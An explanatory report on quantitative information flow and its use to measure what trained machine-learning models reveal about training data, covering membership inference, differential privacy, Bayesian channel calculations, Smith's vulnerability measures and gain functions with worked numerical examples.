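# Quantitative information flow: measuring what trained models and their outputs reveal

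## What is secret, what is observed, and what counts as a leak

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a system reveals about a secret to someone who can watch its behavior. The system may be a login page, a voting machine, an encryption chip or a machine-learning model. The secret is the value an observer wants to learn, and the observation is what the observer can see. The theory treats the system as a channel, a table that gives the probability of each observation for each value of the secret. The leak is how much the observation improves the observer's guess about the secret.

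Encryption and access control protect stored data, but they do little to stop people from learning about it through outputs or behavior that depend on it. The lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow* list password checking, election tallies and the timing of decryptions as examples. If some keys take longer than others, someone who times a decryption can narrow down which key was used without ever seeing it. A trained model is another example, because its behavior depends on its training data.

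### How training data gets into a model

A training set is a collection of examples, such as labeled photographs or passages of text. The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which usually start out random. At each step of training, a computer draws a small batch of examples, runs the model on each one, and calculates the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right answer. It then calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the direction of change that would increase the loss and how strongly a small change would affect it. The computer averages these gradients over the batch and moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. Training stops after many thousands of steps, and the weights at that point are the finished model.

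The final weights are the starting weights plus a long series of updates, each calculated from particular examples. Some of those examples leave a trace that an outsider can detect. To test for this, researchers often add a "canary" to the training data, a record with a deliberately wrong label, such as a photograph of a cat labeled as a truck. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that has memorized the canary will return the wrong label and show a much lower loss on it than a model that never saw it. Anyone who can see the loss can then tell the two models apart.

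The mark can also be partial. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a small example in which ordinary linear regression on the points (0,0) and (1,1) produces the line f(x) = x. Nobody can recover the two points from that line, since (1,1) and (2,2) produce the same one. But an observer who knows that the training set held exactly two records with different x values can conclude that both lie on the line. This rules out a record such as (3,5). If the observer also knows from elsewhere that one record has x = 2, its y value must be 2.

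### What the observer wants to learn

Whether the regression line leaks therefore depends on what the observer wants to learn. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) sorts the attacks in the research literature by goal. Three of those goals concern individual records.

- **Membership inference** is guessing whether a particular record was in the training set. This sounds harmless until one looks at what the set contains. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain infection, then learning that a person's record was used amounts to learning the diagnosis.
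- **Attribute inference** is guessing an unknown field of a record from the fields the observer already has, as with the missing y value above.
- **Reconstruction** is recovering the record itself, in whole or in part.

Salem and colleagues also describe property inference, which tries to learn facts about the training set as a whole, such as which testing environment produced a malware detector's training samples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it alongside membership inference and reconstruction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It is a concern for a company that wants to keep its methods secret, but less so for the people in the data.

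Which goal matters depends on the data. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, give the example of the census, which includes almost everybody. Membership is therefore not secret, but an observer who inferred a named person's race or age from a published model would learn something private. With the hospital's model, the harm comes from revealing membership.

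An observer can guess a secret correctly even if the model leaks nothing. Salem and colleagues mention the extreme case of an attribute that can take only one value, which every observer gets right. In a more ordinary case, suppose that 90 percent of the patients in a region do not smoke. An observer who always answers "non-smoker" is right 90 percent of the time without the model. If access to the model raises that to 92 percent, the model accounts for only the increase of two percentage points. Any measure of leakage therefore needs a baseline, which is the success rate the observer would achieve from prior beliefs alone.

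A membership attack that is no more accurate than a coin toss on average across a population may still work well against particular people. These people are likely to be outliers, since a model can rarely get an odd record right unless it trained on that record. Salem and colleagues note that a test measures average risk if its targets are drawn at random, and worst-case risk if the attacker picks the target.

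### How much the observer sees

Observers also differ in how much access they have. At the low end, an observer can send inputs to a model and read the replies, as customers of an online service do. Security researchers call this black-box access. How much it reveals depends on what the service returns. Some services return a confidence score for every possible label. A classifier's confidence in the right label usually determines its loss on that example, and the loss exposes a canary. Other services, including some spam filters, return only the top label, which gives the observer much less information per query.

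White-box access means having the final weights. The observer may have downloaded them, found them in a phone app, or copied the model by querying it enough times. This observer can compute any reply, and so sees everything a customer of the online service sees and more.

A stronger observer sees every update during training. This happens in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) models an eavesdropper who sees the averaged, noisy update from each round but never an individual gradient.

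Most models are not trained this way, and only the finished version is released. The mathematics still tends to assume the strongest observer. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* that the standard analysis of private training assumes every intermediate model is public because researchers do not know how to prove the guarantees otherwise. Cherubin and colleagues tried to derive tighter limits for an observer who has only the final weights, but reported that they could not. A limit that holds against the strongest observer also holds against weaker ones, so it is safe to use, but it may greatly overstate what a customer typing queries can learn. Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer who computes all the gradients in-house and publishes no intermediate versions rules out the strongest observer.

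With language models, the secret need not come from training. An operator may put private instructions or a customer's file into the model's context, the text the model processes before it answers. The instructions or file are then the secret, and the observer usually sees only the replies.

### Why the field measures leaks instead of forbidding them

Noninterference formalizes the rule that nothing should leak. A program satisfies it if changing the secret never changes its public output, as long as the public inputs stay the same. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) credits noninterference to Goguen and Meseguer.

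Hardly any useful program can satisfy noninterference. *Preface to the special issue on quantitative information flow* (Andrés, Palamidessi and Smith, 2014) takes as its basic example the login program, which reveals that the real password is a different one whenever it rejects a wrong password. If the password is a random four-digit PIN, one rejected attempt reduces the possibilities from 10,000 to 9,999 and raises the chance that the next guess is right from 0.01 percent to 0.010001 percent. A program that prints the PIN on the screen raises that chance to 100 percent. Both programs violate noninterference, and the rule gives no basis for preferring one to the other.

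Noninterference is also too strict for elections, because a tally has to depend on the votes, and a unanimous result reveals every ballot. It would rule out machine learning, because a training procedure that satisfied it with respect to its data would produce the same model from every training set and so could not learn.

Quantitative measures of leakage keep the strict rule, noninterference, as a special case. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) compares five measures and shows that, if every value of the secret has positive probability, a program scores zero on any of them exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Above zero the measures can disagree, and much of the theory is about which of them is meaningful for a real attack.

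### Differential privacy

Machine learning already has a widely used standard for limiting leaks, called differential privacy, which developed separately from quantitative information flow in research on statistical databases. It limits how much any single record can affect the output. The 2020 US Census release used it. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google and Meta use it through DP-SGD, a training method that caps each example's influence on a training step and adds random noise. Google's VaultGemma is a language model trained with a differential privacy guarantee.

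Formally, take a randomized procedure M, such as a training run, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbors if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Annamalai and colleagues describe δ as a failure probability, the chance that the guarantee with ε alone does not hold. If ε and δ are both zero, neighboring datasets give identical output probabilities. Since one can get from any dataset to any other by adding or removing one record at a time, all datasets then give identical output probabilities, which is noninterference again.

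*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) spells out what the formula means for membership inference. The rate at which a test correctly answers "member" is at most e^ε times the rate at which it wrongly does so, plus δ. Take a test that wrongly answers "member" 1 percent of the time, with δ at 0.00001:

- With ε = 1, it correctly answers "member" at most 2.72 × 0.01 + 0.00001 of the time, or about 2.7 percent.
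- With ε = 8, the same sum comes to about 30, or 3,000 percent, which is no limit at all.

Applying the formula to the test's "not a member" answers helps a little in the second case but still allows a success rate of 99.97 percent.

Values like 8 are realistic. Modi and colleagues cite 2022 results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in which private training reached about 60 percent accuracy with ε around 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80 percent. Ordinary training exceeds 99 percent. A developer who wants a useful model may therefore get a guarantee that is mathematically sound but, taken literally, gives almost no protection. The actual risk could be much lower, and one reason to use quantitative information flow is that it can address narrower questions, such as how well an observer with a given goal and a given view could do.

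A differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* treats a prompt and everything the training run derives from it as one record, so protection for a person who contributed several prompts weakens with each one. Some definitions of "neighboring" datasets add or remove a record and others replace one. Annamalai and colleagues note that the replacement version is typically about twice as strong for the same ε. Two published values of ε may therefore not be comparable. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued advice on reading such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

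### Where the theory came from

Research on quantitative information flow began with ordinary programs. Dorothy Denning worked on it in the early 1980s and a few others followed, but according to Andrés and colleagues it attracted little attention until a 2001 paper by Clark, Hunt and Malacaria on programs that leak confidential data. Researchers then applied it to anonymity networks and to physical side effects of computation. By 2012 they had used it to analyze timing attacks on RSA encryption, leaks through bugs in the Linux kernel, and attacks that exploit a processor's memory cache.

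Much of this work took its measure, Shannon entropy, from communications engineering. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued that this was a mistake, since a secret can have very high entropy and still be easy to guess, and proposed measuring the chance of guessing it in one try. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) began to connect the theory with differential privacy, the database researchers' standard. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) extended Smith's idea to observers with other aims, such as learning part of the secret, finding a value close to it, or guessing it within several tries. The 2020 textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, McIver, Morgan, Palamidessi and Smith, gathered the results into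 one framework.

Research on attacks against machine-learning models developed separately, with definitions modeled on cryptographic games in which an adversary plays against a challenger and tries to guess a hidden value. Cherubin and colleagues connected this research to quantitative information flow in 2024 by treating private training as a channel whose input is a fact about one record and whose output is the whole sequence of intermediate models. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (2025) applies quantitative information flow to the theory of differential privacy, using channels and gain functions to prove results.

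## How an observation changes what an observer believes

An observation helps an observer only if some secrets produce it more often than others do. The channel matrix has one row for each possible value of the secret and one column for each possible observation. The entry C[x, y] is the probability of observing y when the secret is x. Each row adds up to 1 because some observation always occurs, but a column need not add up to 1.

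If the system has no randomness, every row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. On the login page with the four-digit PIN, if someone types 1234, the row for the PIN 1234 has its 1 under "accepted," and the other 9,999 rows have theirs under "rejected." Randomness spreads a row's probability over several columns. In machine learning, it comes from the starting weights, the choice of batches and any noise the trainer adds. The observer usually does not know the other training records either, so the probabilities also average over what those records might be.

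### A small example

An observer wants to know whether one particular person's record was in a classifier's training set. The secret is therefore "member" or "non-member." The observer submits the record to the service that runs the classifier, and the service returns a "high" or a "low" confidence score. Suppose the channel is:

| | high | low |
|---|---|---|
| member | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| non-member | 0.3 | 0.7 |

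The numbers are invented, but *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports the same tendency in real scores, where examples with a low loss are on average more likely to be members.

Each record has its own table. A model may give a very typical photograph of a cat a high score whether or not it trained on that photograph. The non-member row might then be 0.75 and 0.25, and a high score would be almost no evidence of membership. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives the best possible membership attack under some assumptions about training. The attack corrects for this problem by comparing the model's loss on a record with the typical loss on that record among models that did not train on it. If the two are about equal, the observer learns almost nothing about membership.

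### From prior to posterior

The observer also needs a prior, the probabilities assigned to the secret before seeing anything. The update then follows Bayes' rule, which takes three steps with a table:

1. Multiply each row of the channel by the prior probability of its secret. This gives the joint table, whose entries are the probabilities of each secret and observation occurring together.
2. Add up each column of the joint table. The sum is the overall probability of that observation.
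3. Divide each entry by its column's sum. The result is the posterior, P(secret | observation).

Written as a formula, with π[x] for the prior probability of x:

P(x | y) = π[x] · C[x, y] / p(y), where p(y) is the sum of π[x′] · C[x′, y] over all secrets x′

If the observer starts with a 50/50 prior, the calculation is:

| | high | low |
|---|---|---|
| member | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
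| non-member | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| column sum | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| posterior for "member" | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727 | 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.222 |

A high score raises the probability of membership from 50 to about 73 percent, and a low score cuts it to about 22 percent. Now suppose the observer thinks that only one person in ten with this kind of record was in the training set. The channel stays the same and the prior changes:

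| | high | low |
|---|---|---|
| member | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| non-member | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| column sum | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| posterior for "member" | 0.08 / 0.35 = 0.229 | 0.02 / 0.65 = 0.031 |

A record with a high score still probably doesn't belong to a member. Among 1,000 people, 80 of the 100 members score high, but 270 of the 900 non-members do too, so only 80 of the 350 high scores belong to members.

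Odds make it easier to see what the channel contributes. A high score is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so seeing one multiplies the odds of membership by 2.67 whatever the prior was. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.67 to 1, a probability of 0.727, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2.67 to 9, a probability of 0.229. Sablayrolles and colleagues write their attack in this form, using logarithms so that the evidence from the model and the prior add.

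Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use the same arithmetic to judge published attacks by their precision, the share of "member" verdicts that are correct. For an attack that answers "member" after every high score, precision is the posterior after "high." They take 10 percent as a realistic prior, which they call conservative for many deployments because a training set usually covers a small part of the population. They also require a precision of at least 95 percent, so that the people an attack names cannot plausibly deny that their records were used. With a 10 percent prior, a "member" verdict must then be at least 171 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. To meet this requirement, an attack that catches 80 percent of members can wrongly flag at most 0.47 percent of non-members.

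That is a sensible bar for an observer who needs near-certainty, but an insurer might well act on a rise from 10 to 23 percent. Both would calculate the same posterior and differ only in how useful it is to them.

An observation can also leave the observer less sure than before. With the 10 percent prior, the observer is initially 90 percent confident in "non-member," and a high score reduces this to 77 percent. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a sharper case. A two-bit secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program reveals only whether the secret is 00. If it is not, the observer learns that the first bit is 1, but the chance of guessing the whole secret falls from 7/8 to 1/2, because 10 and 11 are equally likely.

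### The hyper-distribution

Before the system runs, nobody knows which posterior the observer will end up with. The channel and the prior do determine which posteriors are possible and how likely each one is. This collection is the hyper-distribution. In the example with the 50/50 prior it has two members:

- With probability 0.55, the observer believes "member" with probability 0.727 and "non-member" with probability 0.273.
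- With probability 0.45, the observer believes "member" with probability 0.222 and "non-member" with probability 0.778.

The average of the posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, always equals the prior. Here 0.55 × 0.727 + 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.5. An observer therefore cannot expect the evidence, on average, to raise their belief in membership. When the secret has only two values, each posterior can be drawn as a point on a line from 0 to 1, as *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* does. A channel that reveals nothing leaves a single point at the prior. A more revealing channel moves the points outward, and one that reveals everything puts them at 0 and 1.

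This description no longer contains the words "high" and "low". If the service printed "blue" and "green" instead, or swapped the two words, an observer who knew the channel would reach the same beliefs with the same probabilities. Reordering the columns would not change these beliefs or probabilities either. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) proved in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* that the usual measures of leakage depend only on the hyper-distribution.

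Columns can also be redundant. McIver and colleagues give an example with three equally likely secrets and four outputs. Each entry in the second column is twice the corresponding entry in the third, so both outputs lead to the same posterior, which gives the three secrets probabilities 0, 3/5 and 2/5. An observer therefore gains nothing from telling the two outputs apart. They occur with probabilities 5/18 and 5/36, and the hyper-distribution merges them into one posterior with probability 15/36. In the membership example, if the service stamped each reply with a random serial number, its matrix would have many more columns but the same hyper-distribution.

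Dropping the labels loses nothing that matters for leakage. If the prior gives every secret a nonzero probability, one can recover the channel from the hyper-distribution, except for its labels and redundant columns. For example, multiplying the posterior entry 0.727 by that posterior's probability, 0.55, gives the joint entry 0.40, and dividing that by the prior 0.5 gives the channel entry 0.8.

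A rare observation can reveal the secret with certainty. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) gives an example with three secrets, whose prior probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The channel's fourth output is impossible for the two likelier secrets, so an observer who sees it knows that the secret is the least likely one. This output has probability 1/36. The hyper-distribution records this case separately, whereas a single average would hide it.

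### Chaining channels: data, weights, replies

A trainer computes a model's weights from data, and an online service uses those weights to compute the replies a customer sees. Each stage is a channel, and the output of the first is the input of the second. Researchers call such a chain a cascade.

The example's channel could arise in this way. Suppose the finished weights either fit the record closely or fit it loosely. The first channel, W, runs from membership to weights:

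| W | close fit | loose fit |
|---|---|---|
| member | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| non-member | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second channel, R, runs from weights to the score:

| R | high | low |
|---|---|---|
| close fit | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| loose fit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A member can get a high score through either a close fit or a loose one, so the probability of a high score is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. For a non-member, it is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Both values match the original table. Summing over every route from a secret to a final observation is matrix multiplication, so the whole cascade is the product W · R.

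Someone who downloads the weights sees the output of W directly. With a 50/50 prior, this observer's posterior for "member" is 0.4375 / 0.5625 = 0.778 after a close fit and 0.0625 / 0.4375 = 0.143 after a loose one. Both are further from 0.5 than the customer's 0.727 and 0.222, because the noise in R makes the customer's evidence weaker. Processing an output further never increases the leak on average, a rule known as the data-processing inequality.

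The rule can fail on a single run. Soares and colleagues imagine a health database that answers a yes/no query truthfully with probability 2/3. Its engineers add a second step that changes half of the "yes" replies to "no." Suppose the truth is "no," but the first step outputs "yes" and the second step changes that to "no." An observer who saw the first step's output would guess "yes" and be wrong, while one who saw only the final output would guess "no" and be right, so the extra step helped the observer on that run.

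Multiplying the matrices is valid only if the replies depend on the training data through the weights alone. If the service also looks up training records when it answers, the replies depend on the data directly as well, and W · R leaves out that dependence.

*Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a single training step. One channel computes the gradients from the data without randomness, and the next adds noise to them. Because noisy gradients are continuous, the paper replaces the table's entries with probability densities and the sums over observations with integrals.

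### The word "posterior"

In quantitative information flow, the posterior is P(secret | observation), such as the 0.727 above. Some papers on the same attacks use the word for P(observation | secret) instead. Cherubin and colleagues call this the "posterior distribution", and *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) defines a channel's entries as posterior probabilities of an output given an input. In this report, P(observation | secret) is a row of the channel and does not involve the observer's prior.

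The practice of calling the distribution of the weights given the data a "posterior" probably comes from Bayesian statistics, where the weights are the unknown quantity and the data are the evidence. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* considers an attacker who receives samples from that distribution and tries to reconstruct the data. For the attacker the roles are reversed, with the data as the secret and the weights as the observation. Sablayrolles and colleagues use "posterior" in both senses in one paper, first for the weights given the training set and later for membership given the weights.

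Papers on membership inference also use "posterior" in another sense. In *Membership-Doctor* (2022), "posteriors" are the confidence scores a classifier returns for its labels. In the example, those scores are the observation.

Confusing the probability that a member scores high with the probability that a high scorer is a member can produce large errors. The first is 0.8, but with a 10 percent prior probability of membership, the second is 0.229.

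### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that the observer knows both the channel and the prior. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) describes this as the typical assumption in the field. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues contrast their observer, who starts with the entire channel table, with the adversary in cryptographic games, who has to learn a system's statistical behavior by querying it.

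For some systems this is close to the truth. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that scramble each user's data on the user's device before a company collects it. These methods follow short published recipes, so anyone can write down the channel. Nobody can do that for a large neural network. Sablayrolles and colleagues had to approximate their optimal attack because computing it exactly took too much computation. Attackers often train their own models to learn how scores differ between members and non-members of the training set.

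An observer with the wrong prior reaches the wrong posterior. Someone who assumes a rate of 50 percent when the true rate is 10 percent will be 73 percent confident after a high score, when 23 percent would be right. Assuming that the observer has full knowledge, like assuming access to every training update, is safe but may overstate the threat.

The model also places no limit on the observer's computing power. McIver and colleagues illustrate this with a secret prime number p. One channel outputs p², and another outputs p × q, where q is a random prime slightly longer than p. Either output determines p completely, so the two channels have the same hyper-distribution and both count as revealing the secret in full. Taking a square root is easy, but cryptographers commonly assume that factoring the product of two large primes is infeasible. The difficulty of recovering p therefore depends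 on the output's label, which the hyper-distribution discards. McIver and colleagues conclude that an analysis of observers with limited computing power must keep the actual outputs and allow only guessing strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

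## Measuring a leak: vulnerability and gain functions

To get from the hyper-distribution to the size of a leak, one has to decide what the observer does with a belief. The simplest assumption is a single guess at the secret, which earns nothing unless it is right. An observer who wants to succeed names the most probable value, so the chance of success is the largest probability in the prior. In 2009 Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed this number as the basis for measuring leaks. Researchers now call it Bayes vulnerability:

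V(π) = the largest π[x] over all secrets x

The posterior Bayes vulnerability is the observer's chance of success after seeing the output, averaged over all outputs. The joint table gives it directly. In each column, the best guess is the secret with the largest entry, so one adds up the largest entries:

V(π, C) = the sum, over all observations y, of the largest π[x] · C[x, y] in column y

Leakage compares the two vulnerabilities, as a ratio (multiplicative leakage) or as a difference (additive leakage). In the membership example:

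| Prior for "member" | Prior vulnerability | Posterior vulnerability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

With the 50/50 prior, the observer guesses "member" after a high score and "non-member" after a low one, and is right 75 percent of the time instead of 50. With the 10 percent prior, there is no leak by this measure. A high score raises the probability of membership from 10 to 23 percent, but "non-member" is still the better guess after either score, so an observer who can only guess does just as well by ignoring the service. For this channel, the score affects the guess only if the prior for "member" is between about 27 and 78 percent.

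Medical tests for rare conditions have the same problem. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a cancer test that is positive for 90 percent of people with the disease and 7 percent of people without it. If 1 person in 125 has the disease, a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8 percent to about 9 percent. "No cancer" is still the best single guess, so the Bayes leakage is zero, even though few patients would want a stranger to see the result.

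### Smith's two programs

Shannon entropy, the measure that Smith wanted to replace, expresses a distribution's uncertainty in bits as the sum of p · log₂(1/p) over its probabilities p. It is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to find the secret, if each question can ask whether the secret lies in any chosen set. A random 64-bit number has an entropy of 64 bits. Before 2009, the usual measure of a leak was mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the output reduces the secret's entropy.

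Smith's case against mutual information uses two programs that receive a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. With k = 8 the number has 64 bits:

- Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1.
- Program B always prints the last nine bits of the secret.

One number in eight is divisible by 8, so program A reveals the entire secret in an eighth of its runs. In the rest, the observer learns only that the secret is not a multiple of 8, which leaves 7 × 2⁶¹ candidates, or 63.8 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is therefore 1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 63.8 = 55.8 bits. Program B always leaves 55 bits unknown.

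| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy left | 55.8 bits | 55 bits |
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Average number of guesses needed | about 7 × 10¹⁸ | about 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chance that one guess succeeds | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

Program B is slightly worse than program A by mutual information, and hundreds of times worse by the average number of guesses. Yet anyone protecting an encryption key would choose B, because A sometimes reveals the whole key. Both measures are misleading here because they average those runs with the many in which A reveals almost nothing.

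Fano's inequality gives a minimum probability that a single guess fails, based on the remaining entropy. For program B, that minimum is 84 percent, although a guess almost never succeeds. No bound based on remaining entropy alone could be much higher, because program A leaves about as much entropy and a guess there fails only 87.5 percent of the time.

Smith's alternative also measures leaks in bits, but it is based on vulnerability, V. It defines the leak as the fall in min-entropy, log₂(1/V), which equals the base-2 logarithm of the multiplicative Bayes leakage. If a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the multiplicative Bayes leakage is the number of different outputs the program can produce. That number is about 2⁶¹ for program A and 2⁹ for program B, so A leaks about 61 bits and B leaks 9.

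Smith also pointed out a weakness in the new measure, which is that the leak from one query does not determine the leak from several. Testing whether a four-digit PIN equals 1234 and testing whether it is at least 5000 each have two possible outcomes, so each doubles the chance of a correct guess, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But after ten equality tests the chance is 11 in 10,000, while after ten well-chosen comparisons it is more than 1,000 in 10,000.

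### The reply to Smith

Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, replied that the measures describe different things. Entropy describes how much information an attacker gains, vulnerability describes how likely a guess is to succeed, and the expected number of guesses describes how long a search takes.

Malacaria also objected that Smith's comparison depends on the uniform prior. Suppose the observer knows in advance that the secret is not divisible by 8. Program A then always prints 1 and leaks nothing, while program B still reveals the last bits, so B is worse by Smith's measure. Malacaria grants that such a prior may seem pathological, but argues that a judgment about code should not rest on one prior. For programs without randomness, Malacaria shows that the measures agree when the comparison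 must hold for every prior. If one program never leaks more than another by mutual information, whatever the prior, then it never leaks more by Smith's measure or by the expected number of guesses. The measures rank Smith's two programs differently because neither program is worse than the other for every prior.

This does not make mutual information a good measure for someone with a particular secret to protect. Cryptographic keys usually do come from a uniform distribution, and for them program A is as bad as Smith says. Malacaria's point about different questions is more convincing. In the membership example with the 10 percent prior, the mutual information is about 0.07 bits, so it reflects a leak that Bayes vulnerability misses.

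### Gain functions

In 2012 Alvim and colleagues made the observer's aim part of the measure. A gain function g(w, x) gives the observer's reward for taking action w when the secret is x. The action is often a guess, but it can be anything the observer might do, including nothing. The g-vulnerability is the expected reward of the best action:

V_g(π) = the largest value, over all actions w, of the sum over x of π[x] · g(w, x)

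After an observation, the observer chooses the best action for the posterior. The posterior g-vulnerability is the average of the resulting rewards over all observations. Different aims need different gain functions:

| Aim | Action | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the secret exactly | Name one value | 1 if it is the secret, otherwise 0 |
| Guess it within three tries | Name three values | 1 if the secret is among them, otherwise 0 |
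| Come close | Name a value, such as a position on a map | 1 minus the distance from the secret, on a scale where the largest distance is 1 |
| Learn one attribute | Name a value, such as "smoker" | 1 if it is true of the secret record, otherwise 0 |
| Avoid wrong guesses | Name a value or stay silent | Positive if right, negative if wrong, 0 for silence |

The gain function in the top row gives Bayes vulnerability.

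Smith had already described a case where the observer's aim matters. Program C always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. After seeing its output, an observer with one guess succeeds an eighth of the time, the same as for program A, and Smith's measure gives both programs a leak of about 61 bits. With eight guesses, the observer always succeeds against program C, because only eight candidates remain, but still succeeds only about an eighth of the time against program A. Program A is more dangerous if a right guess gains 1 and a wrong guess sets off an alarm and loses 1. Its observer knows when the output is the secret and guesses only then, for an expected gain of 1/8. With program C, any guess is wrong seven times in eight, so the observer does best not to guess and gains nothing.

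A gain function with a penalty can also detect the leak that Bayes vulnerability missed in the membership example. Suppose an insurer earns 5 units for each member of the hospital's training set it correctly flags, loses 1 for each non-member it flags, and gets 0 for leaving someone alone. With the 10 percent prior, flagging a person at random has an expected gain of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. The insurer therefore flags nobody, and the prior g-vulnerability is 0. The joint table gives the sums for each score:

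- **High score:** flagging contributes 0.08 × 5 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.13, so the insurer flags the person.
- **Low score:** flagging contributes 0.02 × 5 − 0.63 × 1 = −0.53, so the insurer does nothing.

The posterior g-vulnerability is 0.13. That is a profit of 130 units for every 1,000 people.

The insurer breaks even when the probability of membership is 1/6, or about 17 percent. A high score raises the probability from 10 to 23 percent, which is above that point but below the 50 percent needed to change a simple guess. The 95 percent precision that Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer require corresponds to a penalty for a wrong accusation that is 19 times the gain from a correct one. An observer with those gains would never accuse anyone based on this channel, so the channel's leakage for that observer is zero.

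Mutual information fits into the same framework. Alvim and colleagues (2014) describe an observer who announces a probability for every possible secret and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. The observer does best by announcing their actual beliefs, and the additive leakage then equals the mutual information. This construction requires infinitely many possible actions and unlimited losses, but it means Shannon's measure suits an observer who benefits from every small improvement in a forecast.

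Later work uses the term "gain function" more narrowly. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024) apply the function to the observer's probability of guessing correctly instead of to a pair of action and secret.

### Ratio or difference

For a fixed prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference rank channels in the same order as long as the prior vulnerability is above zero, but they can give very different impressions of how serious a leak is.

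In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals the password of one user chosen at random. The chance of guessing the whole database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. If the observer needs only one password, from any user, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, but the absolute increase is negligible for the whole database and about 0.999 for a single password. The same issue arises with a training set, because an attacker who has no realistic chance of recovering all of it may be satisfied with one record.

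The difference can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more alarming than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though both differences are 0.3. As a rough rule, the 2014 paper suggests treating a leak as significant only if both measures are large.

If the gains are in money, the difference is the observer's expected profit from the attack, which one can compare with the attack's cost. The ratio is undefined for the insurer's gains because the prior vulnerability is 0. Adding 1 to every gain makes the ratio 1.13 and adding 2 makes it 1.065, while the difference stays at 0.13. Multiplying every gain by ten, as a change of currency might, leaves the ratio unchanged but multiplies the difference by ten. The gains therefore need a meaningful zero for the ratio and a meaningful unit for the difference. The ratio's big advantage is that its maximum over all priors and non-negative gain functions,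 the Bayes capacity, has a simple formula.

### Average case and worst case

Min-entropy is only partly a worst-case measure, though Bultan (2021) describes it as one, and Shannon entropy as an average-case measure, in the lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*. Smith's measure assumes that the observer always makes the best available guess, but it averages the success rate over the outputs, which is why program A has a posterior vulnerability of 1/8. A max-case measure uses only the output that helps the observer most, however rare it is, and program A then has a posterior vulnerability of 1.

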